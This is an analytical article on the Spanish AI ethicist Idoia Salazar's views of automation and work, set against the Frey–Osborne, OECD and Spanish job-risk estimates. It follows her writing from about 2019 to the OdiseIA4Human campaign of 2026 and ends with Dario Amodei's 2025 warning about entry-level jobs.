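# Idoia Salazar on AI, automation and the future of work

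## Who Idoia Salazar is and what the forecasts said when she began

Idoia Salazar is a Spanish journalist, university lecturer and author who writes about the social and ethical effects of artificial intelligence (AI). She co-founded and presides over OdiseIA, the Spanish Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of AI. Since her book on robots, published around 2019, she has argued that AI should complement people at work and that education will decide how the change turns out.

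Salazar holds a doctorate in journalism and made her career in the digital media of PRISA, the group that owns the newspaper *El País*, according to the profile that the Madrid-based Fundación Pablo VI published with its notice of the robots book. She ran research and development at PRISA, where her team took part in European Union projects on the semantic web, a way of labelling online content so that programs can process its meaning, and built the results into the group's products. At CEU San Pablo University, she teaches on the international communication degrees and leads SIMPAIR, a research group on the social impact of AI and robotics.

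She has written four books, all in Spanish. *Las profundidades de Internet* (2006) was a guide to information that ordinary search engines miss. *La revolución de los robots* followed more than a decade later. Then came *The Myth of the Algorithm*, for which Global CIO Forum lists the AI specialist Richard Benjamins as co-author, and *The Algorithm and I*, a guide to living alongside "artificial beings". Her later roles lean towards regulation. Her speaker's profile at Tech Show Madrid, a technology fair, includes work on the Spanish government's pilot scheme for AI rules and on the design of AESIA, the country's AI supervisory agency. Salazar writes as a communicator and an ethicist, not a labour economist, and the figures in the debate she joined came from other people.

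### Jobs and tasks

A job is a paid position, and a task is one activity within it. A bookkeeper in a small firm, for example, has one job but at least four tasks: she enters supplier invoices, matches payments against the bank statement, phones customers whose payments are late, and meets the owner to explain why there is less cash than in March. Software can do some of these tasks far more easily than others.

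Automation means that a machine does a task a person did before, as when a program posts invoices to the ledger without anyone typing. If the program instead flags odd payments and the bookkeeper decides what to do about them, that is augmentation, because the machine helps her work better or faster while she stays in charge. One software package may well do both. Either way, she may spend the hours saved chasing debts, or the owner may decide that one bookkeeper can now cover two offices. Economists call the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up the job's exposure, and either outcome is possible when exposure is high.

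By the time of the robots book, Salazar was describing work in terms of tasks. In a passage that Fundación Pablo VI quotes, she wrote that AI systems need not replace "en su totalidad" (in full) the tasks that people do now, though she expected them to do so in some mechanical jobs. The best-known forecast of the time started from whole occupations.

### From 47% to 9%

That forecast came from Frey and Osborne (2013), an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford. *The Future of Employment* estimated what share of US employment computers could technically take over. It covered 702 occupations, drawn from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do.

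They began with 70 occupations they felt confident about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task descriptions and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work if enough data existed. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they judged all of its tasks automatable, and a 0 otherwise. In *Behind the headline number*, the Australian economists Coelli and Borland (2019) counted 37 ones among the 70.

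For the other 632 occupations Frey and Osborne needed a rule. They named three bottlenecks, kinds of work at which machines were then poor: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Nine O*NET ratings stood in for these, finger dexterity, originality and persuasion among them, so that each occupation became a list of nine numbers, $x$. From the 70 labelled cases they fitted a function $f(x)$ that runs high for occupations resembling the ones and low for those resembling the zeros, and they converted it into a probability:

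$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}$$

A value of $f = 0$ gives an even chance, and $f = 3$ gives about 95%. The last step was to count the workers in each risk group. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 formed the high-risk group, which made up 47% of US employment, against 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The data covered about 138 million jobs, so roughly 65 million were in the high-risk group.

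Frey and Osborne checked the model by hiding half the labels and predicting them from the rest. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That is a good score, but it shows only that the model reproduces the experts' opinions, not that those opinions were right. Some of the labels look odd. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the O*NET description of that occupation, as Coelli and Borland point out, includes giving advice, and some of its tasks require interviewing staff.

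The 47% was not a forecast of unemployment. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," Frey and Osborne wrote. They said it could become technically possible to automate the jobs over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Technology that automates one person's job can also augment another's. Frey and Osborne put paralegals in the high-risk group and lawyers in the low-risk one, and they expected computerised legal research to complement lawyers' work for some time.

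Three years later the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, commissioned another study. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used the Oxford scores for occupations to estimate a score for each individual worker. Their data came from the Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC, in which workers report how often they do particular things at work. They gave each American respondent the Oxford scores that matched his or her occupation. Because the survey codes occupations broadly, several scores could fit one person, so they used a repeated weighting procedure that favoured the most plausible. They then estimated how the score varied with what the person did at work. Selling and working with the hands raised it, while influencing people, giving presentations and programming lowered it. They used the resulting formula to score every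 worker in the survey, in the United States and 20 other countries. In the United States, 9% of workers scored 70% or above, which was also the average across the 21 countries.

The figures for bookkeepers show where the difference comes from. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, so all of them counted as at risk. Arntz and colleagues found in another American survey that only 24% of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. The share was 4% for retail salespeople, to whom Frey and Osborne had given a 92% probability. The rest of the workers in both jobs spend part of the day on tasks that machines of that period could not easily do.

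The 70% cut-off then magnifies the difference. For example, an invented occupation might have 100 workers and a score of 0.75. If the occupation is scored as a whole, all 100 workers are at high risk. If the workers are scored individually, and half score 0.85 and half 0.65, the average is still 0.75 but only 50 are at high risk. Something like this happened on a large scale, because the Oxford scores cluster near 0 and 1 while the scores for individual workers cluster towards the middle, with an American average of 38%. So 9% above the cut-off does not mean that automation won't affect the other 91%.

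Some of that bunching is probably a by-product of the method. Scores that come out of a fitted formula generally spread less than the scores that went in, even if every bookkeeper does identical work. The 9% therefore reflects both real variety among workers and the looseness of the fit, and nobody can tell from the headline figure alone how much each contributes.

In their reply, *Automation and the future of work*, the Oxford researchers Osborne and Frey (2018) objected that the lower estimate relied on sex, age, education and income, so that a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi would seem less at risk from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The objection is partly fair, because the formula does include those variables. But it also includes some two dozen measures of tasks, and Osborne and Frey go too far when they deny that the approach is task-based. Their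 better argument is that companies can simplify work to suit the machine, even where workers in one occupation do different things. Farm labourers in 1900 also had varied routines, yet tractors eventually reached nearly all of them in the developed world.

A third estimate offers a partial test of the dispute. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, also scored individual jobs, this time in 32 countries, with a finer list of occupations and measures of the same bottlenecks that the Oxford study had used. They left out the demographic variables, as Osborne and Frey acknowledge. They found that 14% of jobs had a risk of automation above 70%. That share is much closer to 9% than to 47%, so demographic variables such as the taxi driver's PhD cannot explain most of the gap. A further 32% of jobs had a risk between 50% and 70%, and the median job had a risk of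 48%. Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% would therefore raise the share of jobs counted as at risk from 14% to 46%, close to the original 47%. The choice of cut-off matters about as much as the choice between scoring occupations and scoring workers. More recently, a consultants' report by Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues (2026), *Agents, robots, and us*, counted hours of work instead of jobs and estimated that 58% of them could technically be automated in ten European countries.

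Arntz and colleagues explain why none of these percentages measures job losses. Firms adopt technology slowly because of cost, law and a shortage of people who can run it. Workers move to other tasks within the same job. New technology also creates demand for labour elsewhere, and they cite an estimate that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. But they expected people with little schooling to bear most of the burden of adjusting.

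The Oxford scores have also been poor predictors of what followed. When Coelli and Borland compared them with the growth and decline of US occupations from 2013 to 2018, the scores added nothing to the older practice of sorting jobs into routine and non-routine. This was a reasonable test because they checked only whether the riskier occupations fared worse than others and did not treat the 47% as a prediction. But five years is a short period for judging a claim about two decades. All three estimates also predate generative AI, which has since made creative work a much weaker barrier to automation than it seemed in 2013.

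### The figures for Spain

Estimates for Spain varied widely. In *How vulnerable is Spanish employment to the digital revolution?*, Doménech, García and colleagues (2018) at BBVA Research, the economics department of a large Spanish bank, applied the Oxford scores to Spain's Labour Force Survey and found 36% of jobs at high risk. Arntz and colleagues put the figure at 12%, tied with Germany and Austria for the highest on their list.

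The 36% depends on the assumption that Spanish workers do the same tasks as Americans with the same job title, but the evidence is against this. Arntz and colleagues estimated that Spain's high-risk share was 2.8 percentage points above the American one, and that 2.3 of those points arose because people in the same occupations did more automatable tasks in Spain. In *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, a set of conference slides on the 2018 paper, Quintini (2019) compared other countries with Canada and found that differences within occupations mattered as much as differences in the mix of occupations.

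The estimated risk varies even more with schooling. Arntz and colleagues put 56% of Spanish workers with only primary education at high risk, and practically no university graduates. Their formula includes education, which contributed to that contrast, but Frey and Osborne had found the same pattern in the United States without using education as an input.

The OECD's own figures for Spain were higher. That March, Gerrard (2019) reported in the *Euro Weekly News* that 22% of jobs were likely to disappear in their current form and 52% faced a medium or high risk of loss or transformation. The OECD gives the same 52% in its notes on the country. Gerrard does not name the study, but the Spanish figures almost certainly come from Nedelkoska and Quintini, since the OECD average in the article, around 45%, is close to the sum of the 14% and 32% they found.

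The article misread the 52% when it opened with the news that half of all Spanish jobs were at risk of "being replaced by machines". About 30 points of that figure belong to the middle band, and the OECD's *Preparing the Basque Country, Spain for the Future of Work* explains that jobs in this band will likely remain while the skills they require change. A bookkeeper who stops typing invoices and starts checking a program's entries would be counted in the 52% but would still have the job.

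Spain's trade unions were worried about job quality and inequality. In October 2018 the union confederation UGT compared the available studies. *Impact of Automation on Employment in Spain* (2018) found them agreed that AI and robotics would affect several million Spanish jobs within a decade, chiefly by changing their content. On the union's reading, the studies also agreed that the quality of employment would get worse and inequality would rise sharply. Counts of jobs at risk do not measure these changes, which can affect workers who keep their jobs.

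## Her case in books and articles, from about 2019 to 2022

Salazar wrote mostly for general readers. She combined predictions and advice about which tasks people should hand over to machines and what they would need to learn.

### The robots book

In passages from *La revolución de los robots* quoted by Fundación Pablo VI, Salazar argued for a "less apocalyptic and more conciliatory" future. She wrote that AI need not fully replace people's tasks, but that it will in some mechanical jobs and in some that involve only low-impact decisions. In exchange, she argued, many other tasks will appear in handling the machines' data, as happened in earlier industrial revolutions. She thought people and machines should keep sharing more complex decisions, such as those in health or law, with each making the other more efficient.

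Salazar was surer of some points than others. She predicted flatly that there will "sin duda" (without doubt) be job losses and that new tasks "se crearán" (will be created). She presented the sharing of complex decisions as a recommendation, using "debería" (should). Her opening claim is the weakest, since "no tienen por qué" means only that AI systems do not have to replace whole tasks, and they still might. She wrote that the milder outcome is "en nuestras manos" (in our hands), "o no" (or not), so she was not forecasting that AI will complement people.

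She attached no numbers or dates to her predictions, so they are safe but hard to test. They would hold even if half of all office jobs vanished and only a few thousand people found work cleaning data, because mechanical jobs would have gone and new tasks would have appeared. The "many" new tasks she predicted could also produce few new jobs. Whether new tasks make up for lost ones is an empirical question, and she does not try to answer it in the quoted passages.

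The phrase "low-impact decisions" sets Salazar's argument apart from the forecasts of the time. Frey and Osborne asked what machines could technically do, while Salazar asked how much depends on the decision. Hardly anyone suffers when a program sorts an email wrongly, but a patient could be seriously harmed when a program makes the wrong decision about surgery, even if the two programs are equally easy to build. Her reason for keeping a doctor involved would therefore still apply if software read scans better than the doctor.

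But this kind of reason protects nobody unless someone writes it into a law, a professional rule or a contract. Otherwise, a hospital that finds the software cheaper may let the doctor go. It also covers only part of the workforce. Shop assistants and translators of product manuals make few decisions that affect anyone's health or legal rights, yet much of their work is not mechanical either. For such jobs, the passage offers only the general assurance that AI need not take over everything.

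### The industrial revolutions as a precedent

The book's argument relies heavily on the comparison with earlier industrial revolutions, which Salazar had already spelled out in *Los robots y la Inteligencia Artificial. Nuevos retos del periodismo* (Salazar, 2018), an article for the journal *Doxa Comunicación*. There she described how steam engines came to do in minutes what had taken several people days. The adjustment was long. On her account, most workers adapted to the new jobs that arose and found life easier than it had been in the fields. She cites one work for this and gives no figures on wages or employment. Her claim that life became easier is doubtful for the early factories, which had long shifts and child labour.

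Elsewhere in the same article, Salazar undermines the precedent of steam more seriously by describing the earlier adaptation as "pausada" (unhurried) and saying that AI is advancing too fast for any new generation to grow up with it. She thinks this speed explains some of the hostility towards AI, and she even blames the crisis in journalism largely on too rapid a change within a single generation. If workers coped with steam because they had time, the precedent offers little comfort to a 50-year-old bookkeeper who has to learn new software quickly.

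She returned to the period in *Una ética para los robots*, which Fundación Pablo VI published. She signed the article as a founder of OdiseIA when the observatory began its work. In it she discusses the Luddites, the English artisans who protested in the 19th century against machines that, in her words, "destroyed and depersonalised" employment. She writes that innovations can bring real hardship, but that the advantages machines brought to people's lives overcame the resistance.

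The word "our" matters here because the people who enjoy cheap cloth today are not the artisans who lost their trade. Society can gain over a century even if some workers never recover what they lost, and Salazar does not claim otherwise. Her history supports the view that societies come through such changes, which is a weaker claim than saying that the affected workers do.

### AI that completes

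Salazar thought AI differed from the steam engine in that it seemed to have qualities people had considered uniquely human, so in *Una ética para los robots* she asked what was left for humans.

Her answer starts from the Royal Spanish Academy dictionary's definition of intelligence as the capacity to understand and the ability to solve problems. She argues that people usually also expect whoever makes an intelligent decision to have weighed the context, including the ethical principles of the place and culture concerned. An algorithm can analyse data and may even reach a better-founded conclusion than a person would. But "al menos por el momento" (at least for the moment) it cannot put its decision in context or supply the ethics that would make the decision valid for society.

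Salazar saw the weakness of resting the case on something machines cannot do yet. In the next paragraph she concedes that "for the moment" is all she can say, and then asks whether people should let algorithms make autonomous decisions on important matters, however capable the algorithms become. Her recommendation would stand even if her claim about the limits of machines turned out to be false.

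She gives a practical reason for wanting AI that complements people rather than replacing them. The volume of data grows every second, and humans cannot process it as fast as machines can, so they need algorithms to "augment" their capacity for analysis. Her examples are personalised medical treatment and forecasts based on patterns in data. Her point is sound for cases like these, because a machine that does an analysis no person could have done takes nobody's task away. Her comparisons of AI to the printing press and the washing machine fit this argument less well, because both improved life by automating work that people had done by hand.

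Salazar writes that the final decision is still "ours", and that this need not change unless people want it to. Engineers are the people closest to the decision in the article, and she makes them responsible for checking the data that feed a system so that bias does not harm anyone. In a workplace, though, "we" includes the engineer who designs the software, the owner who buys it, the legislator who may restrict it and the clerk whose tasks it does. These people want different things, and the clerk usually has the least say in the decision.

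Salazar warns that if people keep spreading the idea that machines are superior and will replace humans, the public will probably receive AI less warmly and there will be "un retraso importante" (a considerable delay) in enjoying its benefits. Her 2018 article went further, predicting that without an international code of ethics, AI would provoke rejection and have very little impact on society. She offers no evidence for either prediction. She also wrote in 2018 that more and more companies were investing in robots because a robot does not stop to eat, sleep or take holidays, and does not protest if its pay is poor. This counts against her predictions, since an employer with those motives can buy the machine whether or not the staff like it.

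Another problem with the warning is that it concerns the effects of saying that machines will replace people, and those effects don't show whether the statement is true. Where it is true, workers are better off hearing it early, while they still have time to retrain.

### Journalism as the worked example

Salazar knew journalism first-hand, and she wrote about it much more specifically than about work in general. The 2018 article opens with a magnitude 4.4 earthquake that shook Los Angeles on 17 March 2014. Three minutes later, an algorithm by the programmer Ken Schwencke produced the *Los Angeles Times* report. Salazar uses the case to show that a machine can take over searching for documents, analysing data and writing simple stories from sources that a programmer has chosen in advance.

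She then uses a 2017 report from the Associated Press, a news agency, to describe what happens to everyone else. Automating company earnings reports and baseball tables had given the agency's staff 20% more time, which they spent on longer and deeper stories. New roles were appearing, such as "automation editor" and "computational journalist". A story traditionally passed from the reporter to a news editor, a section head and a proofreader. The new sequence keeps all of these roles and adds a reporter working with AI, and an AI editor alongside the news editor.

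This newsroom is a small example of the robots book's argument, with lost tasks, new tasks and shared work. The account is a single employer's description of itself at an early stage. Managers chose to put the 20% saving into deeper reporting, but a publisher short of money could have used it to employ fewer reporters. The article does not say how many journalists there were before and after.

Salazar describes the article's opening case inconsistently. Early on, she writes that the newspaper's editors always supervise the algorithm, but later she writes that it publishes earthquake stories "sin intervención humana" (without human intervention). An editor's check would make the story a shared task rather than an automated one. The later passage reappears almost word for word in *El algoritmo y yo* (*The Algorithm and I*, Anaya Multimedia), the second of her two books with Richard Benjamins.

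Benjamins and Salazar's earlier book, *El mito del algoritmo* (*The Myth of the Algorithm*), has a wider range of examples. It says that collaboration between AI and humans is already a reality and that the technology is complementing "el trabajo de algunas personas" (the work of some people). The "some" is a sensible qualification. AlphaSense, a search engine for financial documents, saves analysts many hours, which is augmentation as long as the firm keeps its analysts. But the list also includes Betterment, an investment service whose algorithms manage portfolios, a task that the book notes used to require much human effort and technical knowledge. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, students were surprised to learn that the teaching assistant who had been answering their questions was a robot. *The Washington Post*'s program Heliograf produced about 850 articles in its first year.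 In these last three cases, machines do the kind of work that people do or used to do, and the examples do not show whether those people moved on to something better.

The same book has a chapter on jobs titled "Despedido por un robot" (Fired by a robot). Its headings run from "the apocalypse of the world of work" through "learning to work with machines" and "fewer ghosts and more facts" to "employment in the future". Jacques Bughin of the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, is one of the chapter's two guest contributors.

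### What people would have to learn

Education is Salazar's main answer to all of this, but the word covers several different things in her early work.

In the robots book, Salazar chiefly emphasizes public understanding. She told readers that if someone explains the advantages and drawbacks of AI to citizens without too much jargon, the transition will possibly be "un suave paseo" (a gentle stroll) and not a source of social division. *Una ética para los robots* has the same emphasis, with OdiseIA meant to teach people enough to drop their prejudices and look at the real benefits and drawbacks. That may well improve public debate, but it does less for employment, since a clerk who fully understands invoice software can still lose her job to it.

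In the 2018 article, Salazar went further and came close to what economists call reskilling, which means training workers for different tasks or jobs. She wrote that journalists would have to learn to work with AI as well as to report. Workers in every occupation, she added, would have to keep "aprendiendo y reciclándose" (learning and retraining) throughout their careers, and anyone who did not accept this would be left "fuera del sistema" (outside the system). The journal's English version, *Robots and artificial intelligence. New challenges of journalism* (2018), mistranslates the first phrase as "learning and recycling", which hides the point about retraining.

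The sentence is harsh for an author with a reputation for optimism, and it shows that she did not expect the gentle stroll to happen automatically. It also makes workers responsible for a lifetime of study, which is likely to be hardest for people with little schooling, the group that Arntz and colleagues had found most at risk.

By the time of *El algoritmo y yo*, the emphasis had moved to general abilities. The book follows a week in a life with AI, with Wednesday devoted to education. The section "Cómo debo aprender yo" (How I should learn) covers critical thinking, analysis and problem solving. In the closing recommendations, Salazar and Benjamins call for replacing old educational norms with a framework that combines traditional knowledge with creativity, critical thinking, communication and collaboration. They also urge continuous learning at any age and in any profession. They describe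 education as one of the main keys to bringing new technology into society successfully, and ask for policies to support it. Their recommendations do not cover who should pay for an adult's retraining or how that person would live in the meantime.

In one recommendation, Benjamins and Salazar give a reason for education that the earlier texts lack. They write that people must exercise their minds in making decisions or their reasoning will weaken, much as machines have left modern bodies less muscular than those of the 17th century. They foresee "gimnasios de la mente" (gyms for the mind). The next recommendation is to remember that an algorithm's advice is only an option and that the ultimate responsibility always belongs to the person, "al menos por ahora" (at least for now). Together, these recommendations mean that sharing decisions requires more of people than it did in the robots book.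 A doctor who approves whatever the software proposes isn't really sharing the decision, and after enough years of this she may be unable to decide for herself.

Thursday's chapter in the book lists seven challenges for the ethics of AI, and the third is "the future of work and of social benefits". The others are unwanted side effects such as unfairness, responsibility, relations between people and robots, the concentration of power and wealth in a few very large companies, malicious use, and war. Judging by the table of contents, work gets only about a page. By pairing it with social benefits, the chapter treats lost work as a problem for the welfare state as well as for the individual who has to retrain.

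The closing recommendations return to jobs. Benjamins and Salazar write that AI "has not come to replace" people's relationships or professions, and that readers should see it as a complement. Taken alone, this is more reassuring than the robots book, which said outright that some mechanical jobs would disappear. But the next sentence repeats the earlier condition that it is up to people whether they guide the algorithms towards that result or bring about a dystopian future.

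## What she has said since generative AI arrived, from 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, available to anyone with a web browser. The algorithm behind the Los Angeles earthquake story could write only simple reports from a source its programmer had chosen, while the new programs could draft a letter, a legal summary or a lesson plan. This extended automation well beyond the mechanical jobs that Salazar had expected to disappear.

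### No option but to use it

In 2023, for *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA* in *TELOS*, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, Sales asked Salazar and five other Spanish specialists three questions about the state of AI, its ethical challenges and its effect on privacy. Salazar answered that AI was advancing exponentially and that more and more companies were committing to it "porque no es una opción no usarla" (because not using it is not an option). She expected generative AI to spread at every level and bring a social revolution, which people would have to learn to "sobrellevar" (put up with, as with an illness or a burden) so that its impact was positive. That verb is much less cheerful than the "gentle stroll" of the robots book.

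In 2018 Salazar expected AI to be rejected without an international code of ethics, but by 2023 she assumed companies would use it. She offered no evidence for her claim that they have no choice, and it may be wrong for a small firm with little paperwork.

If she is right, though, the pressure she describes continues after a firm buys the software. Suppose two accounting offices both install a program that halves the time spent on invoices. One keeps its two bookkeepers and gives them more advisory work. The other dismisses one of them and cuts its fees. The first office may then lose clients until it does the same. Salazar had written that the outcome is "in our hands", but competition that forces a firm to adopt AI can also narrow its choice of how to use it. She did not discuss this second effect, but she hoped that publicly available resources would let small and medium-sized firms use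 AI as well as the large data companies, partly to make their processes more efficient.

Salazar put human supervision first among the ethical issues. She said people tend to trust the technology too much, so they need technical safeguards and proper oversight, above all where an AI system's action could affect fundamental rights. This is close to her older distinction between low-impact decisions and those in health or law. Her list also included discrimination, explaining how an algorithm reached its decision, disclosing when a machine has produced something, and cybersecurity, but not job losses.

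Sales had not asked about jobs, so Salazar's omission is weak evidence of what she thought about them. But other people in the same feature brought up work unprompted. Jordi Torres, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, said that automation could restructure and eliminate jobs in several sectors, and asked how to ensure a fair transition. Elena Gil Lizasoain, who ran the AI and big data business at Telefónica Tech, expected new specialist roles and changes to existing jobs, and called training essential.

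The most difficult example for Salazar's argument came from Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI in Spain. He said that people in countries such as the Philippines and Pakistan spend hours a day cleaning up the output of language models for €0.50 an hour, and that some work is unpaid. Others label images by hand, as trees or street lamps, for instance. These are the kind of tasks Salazar had predicted in the robots book, where she wrote that handling the machines' data would create many new ones. López de Mántaras gave no source for the pay, and it may not be typical, but his example shows that her prediction can come true without the new work being good for the people who do it.

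### Danger in the use, not the machine

Salazar set out her view of the risks at more length in "En busca de la inteligencia artificial ética" (In search of ethical artificial intelligence), an essay for Innovaspain's yearbook on innovation in Spain, the *Anuario de la Innovación en España*. She wrote it after the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. She concludes that the danger lies in how humans use AI, not in AI itself, "al menos por ahora" (at least for now). She writes that the key is to raise "la consciencia popular y profesional" (public and professional awareness) of the risks and to build in tools that prevent them.

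She lists the automation of tasks first among AI's advantages, ahead of efficiency, processing large volumes of data and personalised services. Her two main examples of risk are bias and unclear liability. An AI system learns from data, so if the data reflect old injustices, it may repeat or worsen them. She says this has already happened in hiring, credit and the courts. Without clear laws, it can also be hard to establish who is liable for an accident or an error. In the essay, she mentions work only when discussing hiring, where the person harmed is someone an employer unfairly refuses a job. She doesn't mention people who lose their jobs to machines.

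It is hard to explain a clerk's loss of her salary as misuse of AI when the program that replaces her posts invoices accurately, treats every supplier equally and leaves a clear record for the auditor. That program has none of the faults Salazar describes. Raising professional awareness wouldn't help the clerk much either, because the owner who dismisses her may fully understand the consequences. Salazar could correctly reply that dismissing people is itself a human use of AI, but she would then need a remedy other than awareness and better design.

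The AI Act supplies part of the legal backing that her earlier case for shared decisions lacked. She explains that the law regulates uses of AI, not the technology itself. Some uses are banned. High-risk uses are those that can affect fundamental rights, medium-risk ones such as deepfakes must meet transparency requirements, and the lowest level covers "automatismos sin riesgo" (automated processes without risk). A hospital or a court therefore has legal reasons to keep a person involved. The invoice program would almost certainly fall into the lowest level, because the categories are based on the harm a system's decisions may do to the people they concern, not on how many employees the system makes unnecessary. So the law that comes closest to Salazar's principle gives little protection to the clerical workers whom the forecasts of the 2010s put most at risk.

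By this time Salazar was pressing for rules more firmly than in her early articles. She presents tougher regulation as an answer to ethics that are sometimes "laxa" (lax), but still warns that too much regulation could stifle innovation.

### Learning strategy instead of technique

Salazar discussed training in 2024 as one of twelve experts interviewed for *Guía para jóvenes sobre el impacto profesional de la inteligencia artificial*, a guide for young people that Deloitte produced with Fundación Princesa de Girona, a foundation that helps them into work. She said people have to learn "a nivel estratégico y de impacto" (at the level of strategy and impact), and that technical training was not the point. She described this as a matter of "cambiar el chip" (changing one's mindset) and suggested that people ask how important the technology will be in their sector and which AI techniques they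 can use to improve their performance.

This is sensible advice for an 18-year-old, who can use the first question to compare careers before paying for a degree. It is also sensible for people whose jobs are safe, since particular tools change quickly and knowledge of their own sector lasts longer. The second question assumes the person will keep doing the job. A bookkeeper who learns to close the monthly accounts twice as fast does her job better, but she hasn't prepared for different work if her employer decides one bookkeeper is enough. Salazar's remark is about using AI better at work, and it falls short of the lifelong retraining she called for in 2018.

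Strategy also doesn't replace knowledge of the trade. Someone who supervises an accounting program has to recognise a wrong entry, and people learn to do that by studying accounts. Patricia Coll, a journalist and lecturer interviewed for the same guide, made a similar point about schools, saying that people without basic knowledge will have trouble understanding the machine's answers. Salazar's demand for human supervision depends on this kind of knowledge, though her remark about training doesn't mention it.

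Most Spaniards saw this differently. Deloitte surveyed 2,580 people aged 18 to 65 in May 2024 and asked how AI would change the importance of twelve skills, on a scale from 1 (much less important) to 5 (much more important). Computing and programming came first with an average of 3.59, and teamwork came last with 2.98.

In the same survey, 65% of people who used AI thought it necessary to find out what training they should get, against 54% of those who did not. Non-users were also gloomier about employment, as 65% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, compared with 44% of users. Voluntary courses are therefore likely to attract more people who are already comfortable with the technology, which is a difficulty for anyone who relies on education. However, the gap in demand for training is only 11 points, and a majority of non-users still wanted to find out what training they needed.

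The conclusions about jobs are Deloitte's and the foundation's, not Salazar's. They wrote that AI would not disrupt the labour market, that it would change tasks gradually and that there was time to adapt. They predicted more human work. One of their arguments uses the example of a textile workshop that had ten weavers before the loom arrived, and designers, salespeople, logistics staff and operators afterwards. They do not say how many new jobs there were or whether any of the weavers got one. Salazar's own account of the industrial revolutions has the same gap.

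The publishers were also calmer about the speed of change than Salazar, who had called AI's progress exponential. Both views may be right, because a technology can improve much faster than companies reorganise around it. But the time available for retraining depends on how quickly companies reorganise, which Salazar did not estimate. Late in a list of proposals, the guide recommends that public institutions promote policies to support workers displaced by automation. This is hard to reconcile with its assurance that AI will not replace jobs, but it addresses workers who have already lost theirs, which Salazar's remark on training does not.

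### From warnings to a campaign

On 20 September 2026, *Diario de León* published an interview with Salazar by Casado (2026), *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA* ("Humanity will disappear, but only if it fails to take advantage of AI"). According to the newspaper's summary, she thinks the world cannot deal with global problems such as climate change and health crises without the best technologies. She had warned about the consequences of delay in her early articles. The headline goes further by making extinction the consequence, although headlines are often starker than what the speaker said.

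Her case for using AI against disease or climate change does not apply to every workplace. Whether an insurance company uses AI to cut its claims staff is a separate decision from whether a research team uses it to look for a vaccine, so people may want the vaccine and still object to the dismissals.

Fifteen days later, on 5 October, OdiseIA (2026) launched OdiseIA4Human, which it describes as an international movement aimed at "building the future of work". Work had barely featured in Salazar's account of AI's risks in 2023 and 2024, but the new campaign centred on it and presented it as an opportunity. In the announcement, OdiseIA asks how far people can go when they learn to collaborate with AI, and promises less "paralysing fear" and more shared responsibility. Salazar, the campaign's spokesperson, said people had been talking about the risks for years, "con razón" (rightly), and that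 society now needed to agree on the future it wants and make AI a true ally.

The organisers call this "human–human alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to act on people's values and intentions. OdiseIA argues that people must first settle which values to protect and what limits to set. That order is reasonable, but disagreements about jobs are often about money. An employer and a clerk may both value dignity and autonomy and still disagree over who should get the savings from a new program. The announcement addresses individuals, companies, schools and public authorities. It does not mention trade unions, which negotiate over how such savings are shared, or describe any procedure for reaching agreement.

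One of the campaign's four parts, the OdiseIA4Human Report, is to analyse trends and scenarios for AI's impact on work between 2027 and 2030, with a look ahead to 2035. This could be the most useful part for workers, because someone considering a two-year course needs to know which tasks are likely to change before it ends. It could also add dates to an argument that has had none. But scenarios are not forecasts, and a report that described one good future and one bad one, with no estimate of which is more likely, would be as hard to test as the robots book. OdiseIA has not named the researchers or explained their methods.

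Entrants to the competition, the OdiseIA4Human Challenge, are invited to create "the profession of the future" by combining human abilities with AI. Salazar has long predicted that new tasks will appear, and the competition is a chance for the public to think of some. A good entry might give a student an idea for a career or a business, but a profession also needs someone to pay for it. For example, if a contestant proposes an independent checker of the software that hospitals use to rank emergency patients, the job will exist only when hospitals decide to hire such people or a law obliges them to. The organisers promise finalists a place at the summit, but their announcement does not mention employers ready to try out the ideas.

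That summit will take place on 23 February 2027 and bring together research, prominent speakers and "experiencias reales" (real experiences). These experiences could be valuable to workers if the organisers include people whose jobs have shrunk or disappeared, as well as companies with successes to present. The fourth part, a community, will be open internationally to anyone who wants to contribute to responsible AI. It is the vaguest of the four, and OdiseIA does not say what it would offer members who are looking for work.

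The backing is narrow for an international movement. Salazar leads both of its promoters, OdiseIA and OdiseIA4Good, which grew out of OdiseIA. The competition absorbs the GENIA prizes, which Deloitte runs with a chair in generative AI at CEU San Pablo, Salazar's university. OdiseIA names no outside funder for the report, the summit or the community.

It also gives no budget, no target for the number of workers to reach and no plan for retraining them. Like the recommendations in *El algoritmo y yo*, it leaves out income support. So far the organisers have offered workers a competition to imagine the next profession, but no way to pay for the move into it. Launch announcements are short, and the organisers may still address this in the report or at the summit.

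## Her view beside forecasts of mass unemployment and the evidence so far

OdiseIA's campaign assumes society still has time to agree on the future of work it wants. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, thinks there may be little time. In May 2025 he warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%.

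### Amodei's warning

The forecast, which appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), covered office work in professions including technology, finance, law and consulting. Amodei expected AI models to match or beat people at more and more tasks. At the time, people mostly used AI to help with their jobs, but he thought that within a couple of years or less companies would increasingly use it to do those jobs instead. Employers would stop creating posts, then stop replacing people who left, and finally give existing work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive, saw AI disrupting entry-level jobs first. One of his examples was junior lawyers, who used to learn their trade by reviewing documents.

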